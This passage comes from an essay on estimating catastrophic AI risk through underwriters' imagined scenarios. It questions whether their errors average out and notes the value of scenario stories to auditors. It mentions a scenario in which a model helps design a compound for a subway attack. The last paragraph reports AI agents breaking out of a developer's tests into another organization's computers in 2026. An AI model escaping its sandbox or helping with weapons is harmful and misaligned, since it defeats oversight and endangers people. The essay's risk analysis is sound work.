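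This result measures her error against the underwriters' figure, not the true expected loss, so it does not prove that speculation makes estimates more accurate. If the true expected loss were $50 million a year, her $100 million would be closer than their $500 million. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that imagined losses get no "reality check", and they add random errors to their calculation, but they assume that these errors average out to zero. Underwriters who have read the same alarming articles, or who share an interest in selling cover, could all err in the same direction, and more rounds would not correct them. Carpenter and colleagues also worry about underwriters who greatly exaggerate a danger, and about analysts who feel so well prepared that they forget there may be dangers nobody has imagined. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should reduce some of these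 problems.

The stories may be more useful to an auditor than the totals. Carpenter and colleagues want them to include the points where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, the model could have refused to design the compound, and the laboratory could have kept the terrorist out. An auditor can test whether the model refuses without relying on the underwriters' estimate of the attack's probability.

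An underwriter can also check her estimates for the early steps of each scenario. She may never learn whether she was right about a catastrophe, but if she had estimated at the start of 2026 that AI agents would break out of a developer's tests and into another organization's computers once in ten years, the events of that spring and summer would have shown that her estimate was too low.
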